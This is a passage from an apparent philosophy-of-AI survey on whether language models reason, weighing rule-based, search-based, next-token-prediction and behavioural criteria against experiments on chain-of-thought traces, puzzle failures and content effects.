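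One possible reply is that the program has no thoughts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are describing transitions between *mental* representations, which have meanings, and the letter "P" may mean nothing to a theorem prover. But then the program doesn't reason because its states aren't thoughts, and the account of inference doesn't explain what makes a state a thought. Theories of representation may not exclude these machines either. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about that thing for the system to use. They add that the designers' intentions might supply this function in some artificial systems. The designers of a calculator intend its states to stand for numbers.

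Another reply is to require some form of endorsement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition "rich" if the person is disposed to endorse it by thinking "P, therefore Q". They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but still infers by it. Her inferences are bare but not rich. Requiring richness would exclude a program that only adds formulas to a list, but it might not exclude one that also notes which earlier formulas support each new one. Whether such a note expresses the thought "therefore" raises the earlier question about thoughts again.

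Requiring the feeling of rightness that Melis appeals to would exclude both machines more clearly. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that a person's inference typically involves such a feeling in addition to one thought causing another. But if every inference needed the feeling, the rule-governed view would lose much of its appeal, because it would no longer cover steps that nobody notices or approves of. Shea makes the claim only about typical inferences by a whole person, so it leaves open what to say about simpler processes.

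Laukaityte and Colombo define inference as a transition between representations that we can assess as more or less rational, in the context of information that matters to an organism. A calculator would not seem to meet this definition, because nothing matters to it, but Laukaityte and Colombo allow that certain artificial systems might make inferences.

Defenders can also accept the result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that thinking through even an ordinary problem involves much more than inference, such as searching memory, weighing probabilities, drawing analogies and imagining situations. A theorem prover could make real inferences without doing any of this. Saying that it infers without being much of a thinker sounds less strange than saying that it reasons. This seems the most consistent reply, because if inference is a kind of process, a simple machine may well carry it out.

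### Steps or whole systems

People think using more than one kind of process. To multiply 17 by 8, you might remember that seven eights are 56, write down the 6 and carry the 5. Remembering 56 is content-specific, while carrying works the same way for any digits. Shea thinks that human concepts are useful because they take part in both kinds of step. The concept of a cat is linked directly to how cats look, so you recognise one at once, and it is also used in general arguments about cats.

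Content-specific steps are quick, but a system needs a great deal of training to acquire them, and training for one kind of input may not help with another. Content-independent steps work on new material straight away, but it is hard to choose what to apply them to, since a thinker with many beliefs could combine those beliefs in very many ways. Steps can also change from one kind to the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that an inference repeated many times may turn into an association yet still feel like an inference.

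The criterion primarily classifies individual steps as inferential or not. To say that a whole system reasons, we also need a threshold, such as taking inferential steps sometimes or most of the time. It is often more useful to ask whether the system reached a particular answer by reasoning, because a person or a language model may infer one answer and recall the next.

In a comment on Laukaityte and Colombo's article, Paul Bello objects to placing everything on one spectrum. Deliberate human reasoning seems more flexible than unconscious processing, and he suspects that the real differences lie in a system's capacities. This is a fair reason to look beyond single steps. But we can describe a capacity for reasoning by the inferential steps a system can take and the range of subjects on which it can take them, so sorting steps is still the place to start.

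### Why it matters what happens inside

Boghossian suspects that following a rule in inference is basic and can't be analysed further. If he is right, the process view is wrong to hold that the correct description of a mechanism would explain what inference consists in. Defenders of the process view count the chain program, but not the lookup table, as a candidate for reasoning because only the program combines the statements, even though both give the same answers.

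The processing has to be described at the right level. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, which multiply and add numbers in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. If this were enough for reasoning, every network would reason. Shea applies his distinction to the patterns of activity that represent what the network is dealing with, such as edges, shapes or words. He says it is an empirical question whether the steps between these patterns are content-specific. The general design of transformers doesn't settle it, since transformers can learn to track variables in a content-independent way.

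Neither correct answers nor mistakes are good evidence of whether a system has a rule built in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a mind can have a built-in rule even if systematic errors mean that only a small percentage of its transitions follow it. A mind can also behave as the rule requires without having the rule. This could make the view too easy to defend, since any failure might be blamed on interference. To prevent that, they count something as a performance error only if another system interrupted the process or the cause lies at a lower level, as when a blow to the head disrupts someone's thinking. To explain a language model's failure on a logic puzzle this way, a defender would have to find both the rule inside the network and whatever interfered with it.

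## The view that reasoning is a search whose length depends on the problem

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts that continues until it connects the concepts in a question to those in its answer. Both the next step and the stopping point must depend on what the system has found so far, so taking several steps isn't enough. This definition is stricter than the rule-governed view, whose defenders count a single application of modus ponens as an inference.

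They write such a search as a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, and each state s is what the system has worked out so far. Each f is an operation that the system chooses based on the previous state and uses to produce the next one. After every step t, the system applies a stopping test, H(x, sₜ), which equals 1 if it has reached its goal. The number of steps, k, is the first t for which H(x, sₜ) equals 1.

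The chain program in the height task fits this formula. Suppose the question is "Bea or Eve?" The problem x is the six statements plus the question, and a state is the person the program has reached. Each operation moves one link down the chain, so the states are Cal, Dee and Eve. The test equals 1 when the program reaches the other person in the question or the end of the chain, so here k = 3. "Bea or Cal?" takes one step and "Ann or Gus?" takes six. The score learner doesn't search, because it makes a single comparison for any question.

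### Recalling, associating and searching

Nwadike and colleagues separate reasoning from two easier ways of getting a right answer. *Memorization* is reproducing something almost word for word, as when a model has stored the fact that "appeal to ignorance" is the name for arguing from a lack of evidence. *Comprehension*, in their narrow sense, relies on learned associations that survive rewording. A model asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" just because the words go together. Reasoning requires a search. One question describes a study in which a special programme helped young children succeed at school, and asks what is wrong with concluding that it would help all children. To answer, a system has to try out different readings of the argument.

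Whether a question requires reasoning can depend on the system answering it. Someone who has seen three maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 of them may solve the next by practised association alone.

Nwadike and colleagues trace their distinction to Aristotle, Descartes and Locke. Descartes separated intuition, in which a clear and attentive mind grasps something at once, from deduction, in which it infers one thing from others it knows. Locke wrote that we see directly that white is not black. He called it reasoning when the mind must bring in intermediate ideas to discover whether two ideas agree. Locke's account is closer to the paper's definition, but neither philosopher says in these passages that the number of steps must vary with the problem, and Descartes's deduction seems to cover a single step. The requirement that the number vary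 comes more from computer science.

### Why the line looks sharp

Unlike most criteria for reasoning, this one seems not to need a threshold, because the number of successive steps a system can take either has a fixed limit or grows with the problem.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute. Computer scientists study such limits using circuits of simple gates, which output yes or no depending on whether, say, all or most of their inputs are yes. For longer inputs, the circuits may have more gates (the number can grow as a fixed power of the input's length) but not more layers. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. It includes counting, which many gates can do in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems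 in TC0.

Following long chains is probably not one of them. In a height task with a large crowd, and with statements that don't arrange everyone in a single line, it follows that Bea is taller than Eve exactly when some chain of statements leads from Bea to Eve. This is the directed graph connectivity problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every length.

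Writing lifts the limit, because each token gives the model another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for somewhat idealised transformers. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, it adds little. If it grows as the square of the length, the model can solve the connectivity problem. With any polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. (Text isn't essential here, since a network can also gain steps by running the same layers repeatedly on its own internal activity, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.)

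*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in experiments. The task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. In a single pass, two-layer networks could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer networks about 30 and eight-layer networks about 110. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got the right answer even for the longest series, of 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this writing with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 60.

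### Every real machine is finite

The theorems concern inputs that grow without bound. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) calls this a useful abstraction and notes that a real transformer can take in only a fixed amount of text, such as 256,000 tokens. A model's written steps must fit within the same limit, so their number is limited too. The difference between a network that can follow 110 rotations in a pass and one that can write 256,000 tokens is then a matter of how many steps each can take, and we still have to decide how many are enough to count as reasoning.

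People are also finite, and nobody could follow a chain of a billion statements. With only seven people in the height task, a chain never has more than six links, and no theorem shows that a single pass can't handle that.

A defender can reply that a limit matters only if it comes from the method rather than from a shortage of time or memory. The chain program would work for a million people if the computer had room for the statements. This reply seems right, but it draws the line between methods. The theorems show that *some* transformer could follow very long chains by writing, but they don't establish which method any particular trained model has learned. He and colleagues also gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations, 29% after eight, and at most 7.5% for longer series.

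### A single step and a route planner

Boghossian's inference from the rain to the wet streets is a single step of modus ponens. Under the search definition, a system that could only take single steps would not be reasoning. But if a system capable of longer searches took the same step and stopped because it had its answer, the formula would fit, with k = 1. Whether the step counts as reasoning would then depend on what else the system could have done.

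Nwadike and colleagues can accept this, because they offer the definition as a guide to evaluating models, and single steps make poor tests. But the definition works less well as an account of what reasoning is, because it does not easily fit the example that other accounts start from.

The definition also covers a lot of ordinary software. Many route planners use an algorithm called A\*, which keeps a list of places to explore next, always picks the one with the shortest estimated total route, and stops when it reaches the destination. Nwadike and colleagues give web search and looking up a file as practical examples of their formula.

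Even the lookup table can fit the formula. If the entries are in alphabetical order, a program can open the table in the middle, check whether the entry it needs comes earlier or later, and repeat. It will find any of the 152 million entries within 28 comparisons. Each comparison determines the next, and the program stops when it finds a match. To exclude the table, we need the definition in words, which requires intermediate *concepts* that connect the question to the answer. The entries that the program checks along the way belong to other problems and don't connect this question to its answer. But the formula doesn't include this requirement, and spelling it out would take something like the accounts of inference in the rule-governed view.

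### Traces from the wrong problem

A chain of thought often looks like a record of a search, with attempts, corrections and a conclusion. When a person writes out a proof, each line is a key input to the next, but Millière and Buckner point out that this need not be true of a model's chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested this on small models whose written traces a program can check.

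In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of A\* searching it, and the path. The trained model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid search. They then trained another model on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. This model never produced a valid search, but it solved 83.3% of the mazes. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%.

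The group's later experiment had a different outcome. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school maths problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained models on problems of up to 15 operations, again with correct traces, traces from other problems, or no traces.

| Text before the answer in training | Mazes solved (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Maths problems of up to 15 operations solved (Puduppully and colleagues) | Maths problems of exactly 15 operations solved (Puduppully and colleagues) |
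|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Trace from another problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |

An irrelevant trace helped as much as a correct one in the maze experiment, but didn't help at all in the maths experiment. There, the model trained on irrelevant traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. We would expect this from the fixed-depth argument, since a trace unrelated to the problem can't carry partial results forward. The mazes may differ because a path is a long answer, which the model writes one move at a time. That would explain how a model could solve them without a relevant trace, but not why the model trained on paths alone did so badly.

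So correct traces can matter a great deal, but a model may still write a wrong trace when its answer is right. At 23 operations, well beyond its training, the model trained on correct maths traces solved 58% of problems, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. In about half of these invalid traces, the only fault was that some step used a quantity it shouldn't have. The form and arithmetic were correct, so a reader would notice the fault only by going back to the problem.

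Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, but this doesn't reliably produce valid searches. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied this method to a model trained on cave-like mazes, the share of mazes the model solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

If the written text were a search in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, its length should also depend on the problem. One model wrote longer traces for mazes that took A\* longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98, when the mazes were of the kind it had practised on. The correlation fell to 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues report in *Position* (2025) that a model trained on complicated mazes often failed on an empty grid, where A\* needs almost no search, and in many cases wrote until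 it ran out of space. They urge researchers to stop treating such text as a trace of thinking.

Some of the evidence is less damaging than it looks. Puduppully and colleagues took problems with 20 operations and changed which quantity the question asked for. Among correct answers, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The researchers conclude that short traces without unnecessary steps don't prove planning. That is fair, but over 96% of the correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually fitted its steps to the new question.

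### Useful without being readable

A trace can also help a model reach an answer without meaning what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. What they write has to help them continue, but it needn't make sense to anyone else and may leave out calculations they did in their head. For example, a program that builds up a sequence of numbers could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. An observer would think the numbers were wrong, but the program would get the right answer.

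The theorems of He and colleagues show only that, on certain tasks, a transformer can't do better than a shallow circuit unless it uses what the chain contains. They likewise don't establish whether a person could read the chain. A model could therefore meet the search definition even if its text, read as English, described some other process or none.

This reply preserves the criterion but weakens the evidence. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to assess reasoning by reading and checking intermediate steps, which works only if the steps mean what they seem to. They accept that traces are often unfaithful and think researchers should work on making them more faithful. They also propose changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes.

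Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, altered one written step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Altering the arithmetic in school maths problems led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% on harder arithmetic. The model's answers mostly didn't depend on its written steps when the problems were easy, but on hard problems it followed those steps, mistakes included. This is roughly what one would expect if easy problems need few successive steps and hard ones require the model to carry results forward in the text.

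The steps may still have contributed to an answer that survives such a change. In similar experiments, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that chains of thought are redundant, so a model can often recover what it needs from other steps. There is better evidence that text near the end of a chain doesn't affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked how likely each answer was after every step. Models typically settled on one answer abruptly, often in a single step, and then kept writing without changing its probability. Stopping them at that point shortened the chains by up to 55% and hardly affected accuracy. In terms of the formula, the search ended at step k, when the model found its answer, and the later text wasn't part of the search.

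## The view that predicting text is not reasoning

Under the search definition, a model gains something important by writing out its steps. Højer accepts this, but each written step consists of more next-token predictions, and in his view a series of predictions is not reasoning, no matter how long it is or how often it ends in the right answer.

### A map from text to probabilities

Højer starts from a common definition of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He describes a language model as a function that takes a stretch of text, x, and assigns a probability, κ(y | x), to every possible next token, y. (Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel.) After training, the function stays fixed. Given "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are", a good model gives "wet" a probability close to 1.

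Modus ponens would also give "wet", but Højer denies that the model applies the rule. During training, the penalty for each prediction is −log κ(y | x), where y is the token that actually came next in the training text. The penalty is small if the model gave that token a high probability, whether or not the token follows logically from the text before it. Nothing requires the model to treat two logically equivalent texts alike, or to favour a conclusion because the premises entail it. If people usually draw the right conclusion in the training text, the model will tend to do so too, but the same training on text full of fallacies would produce a model that commits them. The apparent logic is therefore a regularity in the data, and it may not hold for the next question.

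According to Højer, a chain of thought doesn't change this, because the same function produces every token. If a model continues "The cat" with "sat", its next prediction is the same as if a user had typed "The cat sat". He would call the process "inference", in the machine-learning sense, and drop the word "reasoning".

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar case about abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. You come home, find the lawn wet and suppose that it rained. A language model might suggest rain too, but on their account it does so because of how people write about wet lawns. It proposes explanations without testing them against the world. They think the instruction "let's think step by step" helps because it prompts the model to imitate how people set out their reasoning,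 which often accompanies correct solutions in the training text.

Højer's description of a model as a function is correct, but it also fits the chain program in the height task, which maps text to answers by giving one answer a probability of 1 and the rest 0. It fits a theorem prover too. If being such a function ruled out reasoning, no program could reason, whatever its design.

The argument therefore depends on the other premise, that nothing in a model's design or training enforces logic. That premise implies only that logical behaviour isn't guaranteed. A model could still have a logical procedure, because a system can acquire an ability that nothing enforced. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than valid argument, yet people can argue validly. Højer cites evidence that models can't enforce logical structure, but he also says that nobody knows whether they could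 in principle.

### What deduction requires

Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, is more specific about what might be missing. According to Wu, a system that deduces must be able to do four things:

- pick out the parts of a premise, such as "dogs" and "mammals" in "all dogs are mammals" (operability)
- keep the meaning of a term fixed from one step to the next (consistency)
- carry relations through to the conclusion, as in going from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all A are C" (structural preservation)
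- distinguish "all dogs are mammals" from "all mammals are dogs" (compositionality)

Rough concepts may be good enough for other kinds of reasoning, such as generalising from past cases, where the conclusion is only probable. A deductive conclusion has to be true if the premises are, and Wu argues that a system that only approximates the four properties can't guarantee this. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all n steps are right is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five steps, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. Wu calls what such a system does a probabilistic simulation of deduction, not deduction with a 5% error rate.

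Wu concludes that making statistical models larger won't turn them into deductive reasoners unless their representations are reorganised. Wu accepts that a network might acquire all four properties through training, and any network that did so would count as reorganised. The conclusion is therefore close to true by definition, since it amounts to the claim that a system whose representations lack the properties, and still lack them as it grows, won't deduce reliably. The substantive question is whether a particular model has the properties. Wu thinks current models don't, because they do worse when the content is misleading or the chain of inference is long, and because they accept plausible fallacies.

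The figures for long chains don't settle that question. A person who makes a mistake once in twenty steps has the same odds of getting a long chain right, and we wouldn't say that she never deduces anything. The figures also apply only if nobody corrects a mistake. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, an unchecked proof of 100 steps would be right about six times in 1,000. Yet Millière and Buckner note that models are increasingly good at competition mathematics that requires valid step-by-step proofs. Either the models' steps are far more reliable than 95%, or the models catch many of their errors.

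### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner call the simple version of the argument from training the *redescription fallacy*: developers first train language models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, and so they can't reason. They object that developers later train the models for other purposes, such as following instructions, and that a system's training objective doesn't completely describe what the trained system does.

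Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate the first mistake with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds until it became a toy. They say WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never refined it as one. A model that developers have tuned to answer questions is more like Play-Doh. They also argue that anyone who reduces a model to a "next token predictor" could go further and call it a number cruncher, which would be just as true. Neither description explains why a model trained on baseball can tell you about no-hitters from the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg.

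The second mistake matters more here. Training a model to give answers that people like may change its function, but it doesn't enforce logic any more than the original training did, so Højer could accept everything about Play-Doh and keep his argument. However, he can't conclude that the trained network has no rule just because the training objective contains none.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine such "debunking" arguments, which replace explanations that mention reasoning or beliefs with deflating ones. They point out that this works only if the two explanations compete and the deflating one is better. Often the explanations don't compete. We can explain why someone took an umbrella by describing her brain cells or by saying that she expected rain, and the first explanation doesn't make the second false. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates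 is a man, therefore Socrates is" is likewise an exercise in both predicting text and logic. The deflating explanation also isn't clearly better. "It predicts the next token" would fit any output, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will get right.

This is a good answer to the view that training on text rules out reasoning, but it is not evidence that any model reasons. A model could complete the sentence about Socrates from memory because the argument is famous, so Shea's argument about Oleg the skittish meerkat would be a better test.

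### Denials that no evidence could change

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, complains that some sceptics have made their position immune to evidence. The main example is an earlier argument by Floridi that language models have no intelligence, however well they perform, because intelligence requires working with meanings and language models work only with the form of texts. The conclusion follows, but no performance could count against it, because the second premise already classes every performance as the handling of form. Gilestro challenges sceptics to say in advance what testable result would change their minds, and to choose one they would also accept as evidence in a person or an animal.

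The charge doesn't apply to every sceptic. A criterion for reasoning is partly a definition, and Boghossian is entitled to include the taking condition in his. The problem arises when someone presents a consequence of the definition as a discovery about models. Floridi and colleagues also say that models lack explicit representations of meaning and causality. That claim is about what is inside a network, so evidence could support or undermine it.

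Højer's position is more open to objection. He proposes two measures of how consistently a model respects logic, but adds that they would show only how stable the model's function is. If so, even a model that never made a logical mistake would not be reasoning, and it is hard to see what result could be evidence that a model reasons.

### Longer and longer puzzles

Many people doubt that models reason simply because they have seen them fail. The best-known failures are in *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Farajtabar and colleagues tested models on four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small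 boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 times on each size of each puzzle. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and used a program to check every move. On small puzzles, models that answered without a chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored at or near zero.

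As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes only 11. The researchers suspect that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

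Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the study's design. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat had no solution, but the models still scored zero on them. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models did very well, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

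The Apple team then removed the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, because it came much earlier. With eight disks the solution has 255 moves, which fits easily within the limit, but the first wrong move came at around move 40. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. They also note that a model might write the program from memory, because code for such a famous puzzle is probably in the training data.

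Lawsen is right that some of the zero scores meant nothing, but the early errors show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when given the instructions. This is evidence that the models lacked a dependable general method for the puzzles. It is weaker evidence about how they solved the smaller ones, although the gap in performance between the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing suggests that familiarity mattered.

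Small models still had trouble later that year. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, answering without its thinking mode, made 22 correct moves on the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127, and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. At move 63, the right total for six disks, the model wrote that it had finished. But if Bubeck is right that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have the problem, the collapse was not caused by text prediction as such, because developers still begin by training these models to predict text.

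### Changes that should make no difference

Another kind of test changes a detail of a problem while keeping its size the same. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how models in 2024 still gave this answer when the riddle was changed to have the mother die, or to stress that the surgeon was a man. Millière and Buckner mention similar failures on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

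*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many more cases. Models have given different answers when researchers reordered the information in a question, rephrased it without changing its logic, or added something irrelevant. Models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, could pass many standard tests of understanding what other people believe, but still failed when the tests were changed slightly. Developers have since replaced these models, so we can't infer from the results how often current ones fail.

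The logic behind such tests is sound. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that answers "the mother" regardless of the riddle's details is probably recalling a familiar answer.

Other failures, however, have different explanations. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens ("str", "aw" and "berry"), without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight. They also say it is unclear how new a question must be before success on it counts as evidence of reasoning. Changing the names in a well-known problem may not be enough, and people also do better on familiar kinds of problems.

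### The same mistakes in people

People often fail to ignore irrelevant content too. The argument "All birds lay eggs; ducks lay eggs; so ducks are birds" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid. The same form of argument would lead to the false conclusion that platypuses are birds, since they also lay eggs. *Belief bias* is psychologists' term for this tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

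The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle from the 1960s, shows another effect of content. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4 and ignore the 7. They do better if the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". The logic is the same, but they then see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

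In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues tested people and language models on judging whether arguments are valid, on the Wason task, and on a simpler task about what follows from a sentence. Both groups were fairly reliable on the simpler task. Both were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and both did better on realistic versions of the Wason task. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later studies that found the same bias toward believable conclusions in models across a range of logical rules.

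Millière and Buckner use Shea's distinction to interpret such effects in people. What you know about ducks gives you content-specific associations, which can help or interfere with a content-independent step. A person who makes a mistake may therefore still have a content-independent procedure that these associations overrode on this occasion, and the same could be true of a model.

But similar mistakes can have different causes. Song and colleagues trace the biases of models partly to their training text, which is full of human errors, and partly to the human raters who help train them. A system that only imitated human arguments would also show belief bias. The parallel therefore weakens an argument against reasoning in models, but it gives no reason to think that they reason as people do.

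Wu thinks human errors are different because people make them when deduction is hard, not because they lack the ability to do it. As evidence, Wu notes that people reason better when they take care and when they have been trained in logic. Improvement with care and training is a reasonable test, but models may pass it too, since those that write a chain of thought consistently do better on reasoning tasks than those that don't.

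A failure by a person or a model counts against the claim that they have a method that works reliably across a whole class of problems. People who turn over the 4 in the Wason selection task show that their grasp of "if" isn't fully general. We don't conclude that they never reason, partly because we have seen them succeed elsewhere. Someone who holds that predicting text is never reasoning can't count a model's successes as evidence that it reasons, because on that view they only reflect patterns in the data. But the failures then only reflect patterns in the data too, so they can't count as evidence unless the successes also do.

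## The view that performance is enough, and the lookup table objection

Others hold that a system is reasoning, no matter how it works, if it reliably does what reasoners do, such as solving unfamiliar problems and defending its solutions under questioning. This can mean either that reasoning is just the ability to perform in these ways, or that reasoning involves something more, which good enough performance shows to be present. People often shift between these claims. The best-known objection, which concerns a giant lookup table, affects the two very differently.

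### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the messages are typed, the machine doesn't have to look or sound human, but the questions can be about almost anything, from chess to poetry.

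Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines took a little longer to reach that level. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 passed for human at least 30% of the time in a two-person version of the game.

A machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks in its own way. Turing called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble us if a machine plays well. Winning would then be enough for thinking, but not necessary. He probably didn't mean the game as a definition of thinking. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that his question was not the same as whether machines think, but "near enough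 for our present purposes".

A conversation can test more than recall. Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, even a sceptic would hesitate to dismiss it as a simple trick.

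### Predicting a system by treating it as a reasoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view a more general form. We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win and will notice a threat to its queen than to trace the currents in its circuits. Dennett held that if such predictions keep succeeding across enough situations, there is little left to ask about whether the system really has the beliefs.

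In the height task, you could predict every answer the chain program gives by supposing that it knows the six statements and works out what follows. The same supposition fails for the score learner as soon as the order of heights changes. The stance distinguishes sensibly between these two systems, but it also predicts the lookup table's answers perfectly.

Kempt and Lavie apply the idea to current language models. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model writes out steps, tests them and corrects some of its mistakes, much as a person does when thinking aloud. Kempt and Lavie call this simulated reasoning and count it as part of what human reasoners do. People also learn to reason partly by copying others, and use shortcuts whose principles they have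 never understood. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models' reasoning is brittle, because the models lack common sense and any grounding in the world.

Simulating addition amounts to doing it, because the result is a real sum, but simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Kempt and Lavie in effect claim that reasoning is like addition. This is plausible for a model that actually uses its earlier steps to find later ones. But their definition depends on the words "one's own intellectual capacity" more than they acknowledge. A student who recites a friend's solution behaves just like one who found it herself. To say which of them solved the problem by her own capacity, we have to know where the solution came from, which is not purely a matter of behaviour.

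### The same evidence that we have about other people

Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the claim about evidence in *Going Whole Hog*. They begin with everyday observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you. If you ask for help planning a weekend in Paris, it suggests what to do and in what order. They then add that some abilities imply others. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Anything that can choose answers to questions, and choose actions that serve its goals, can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that believes, plans and reasons.

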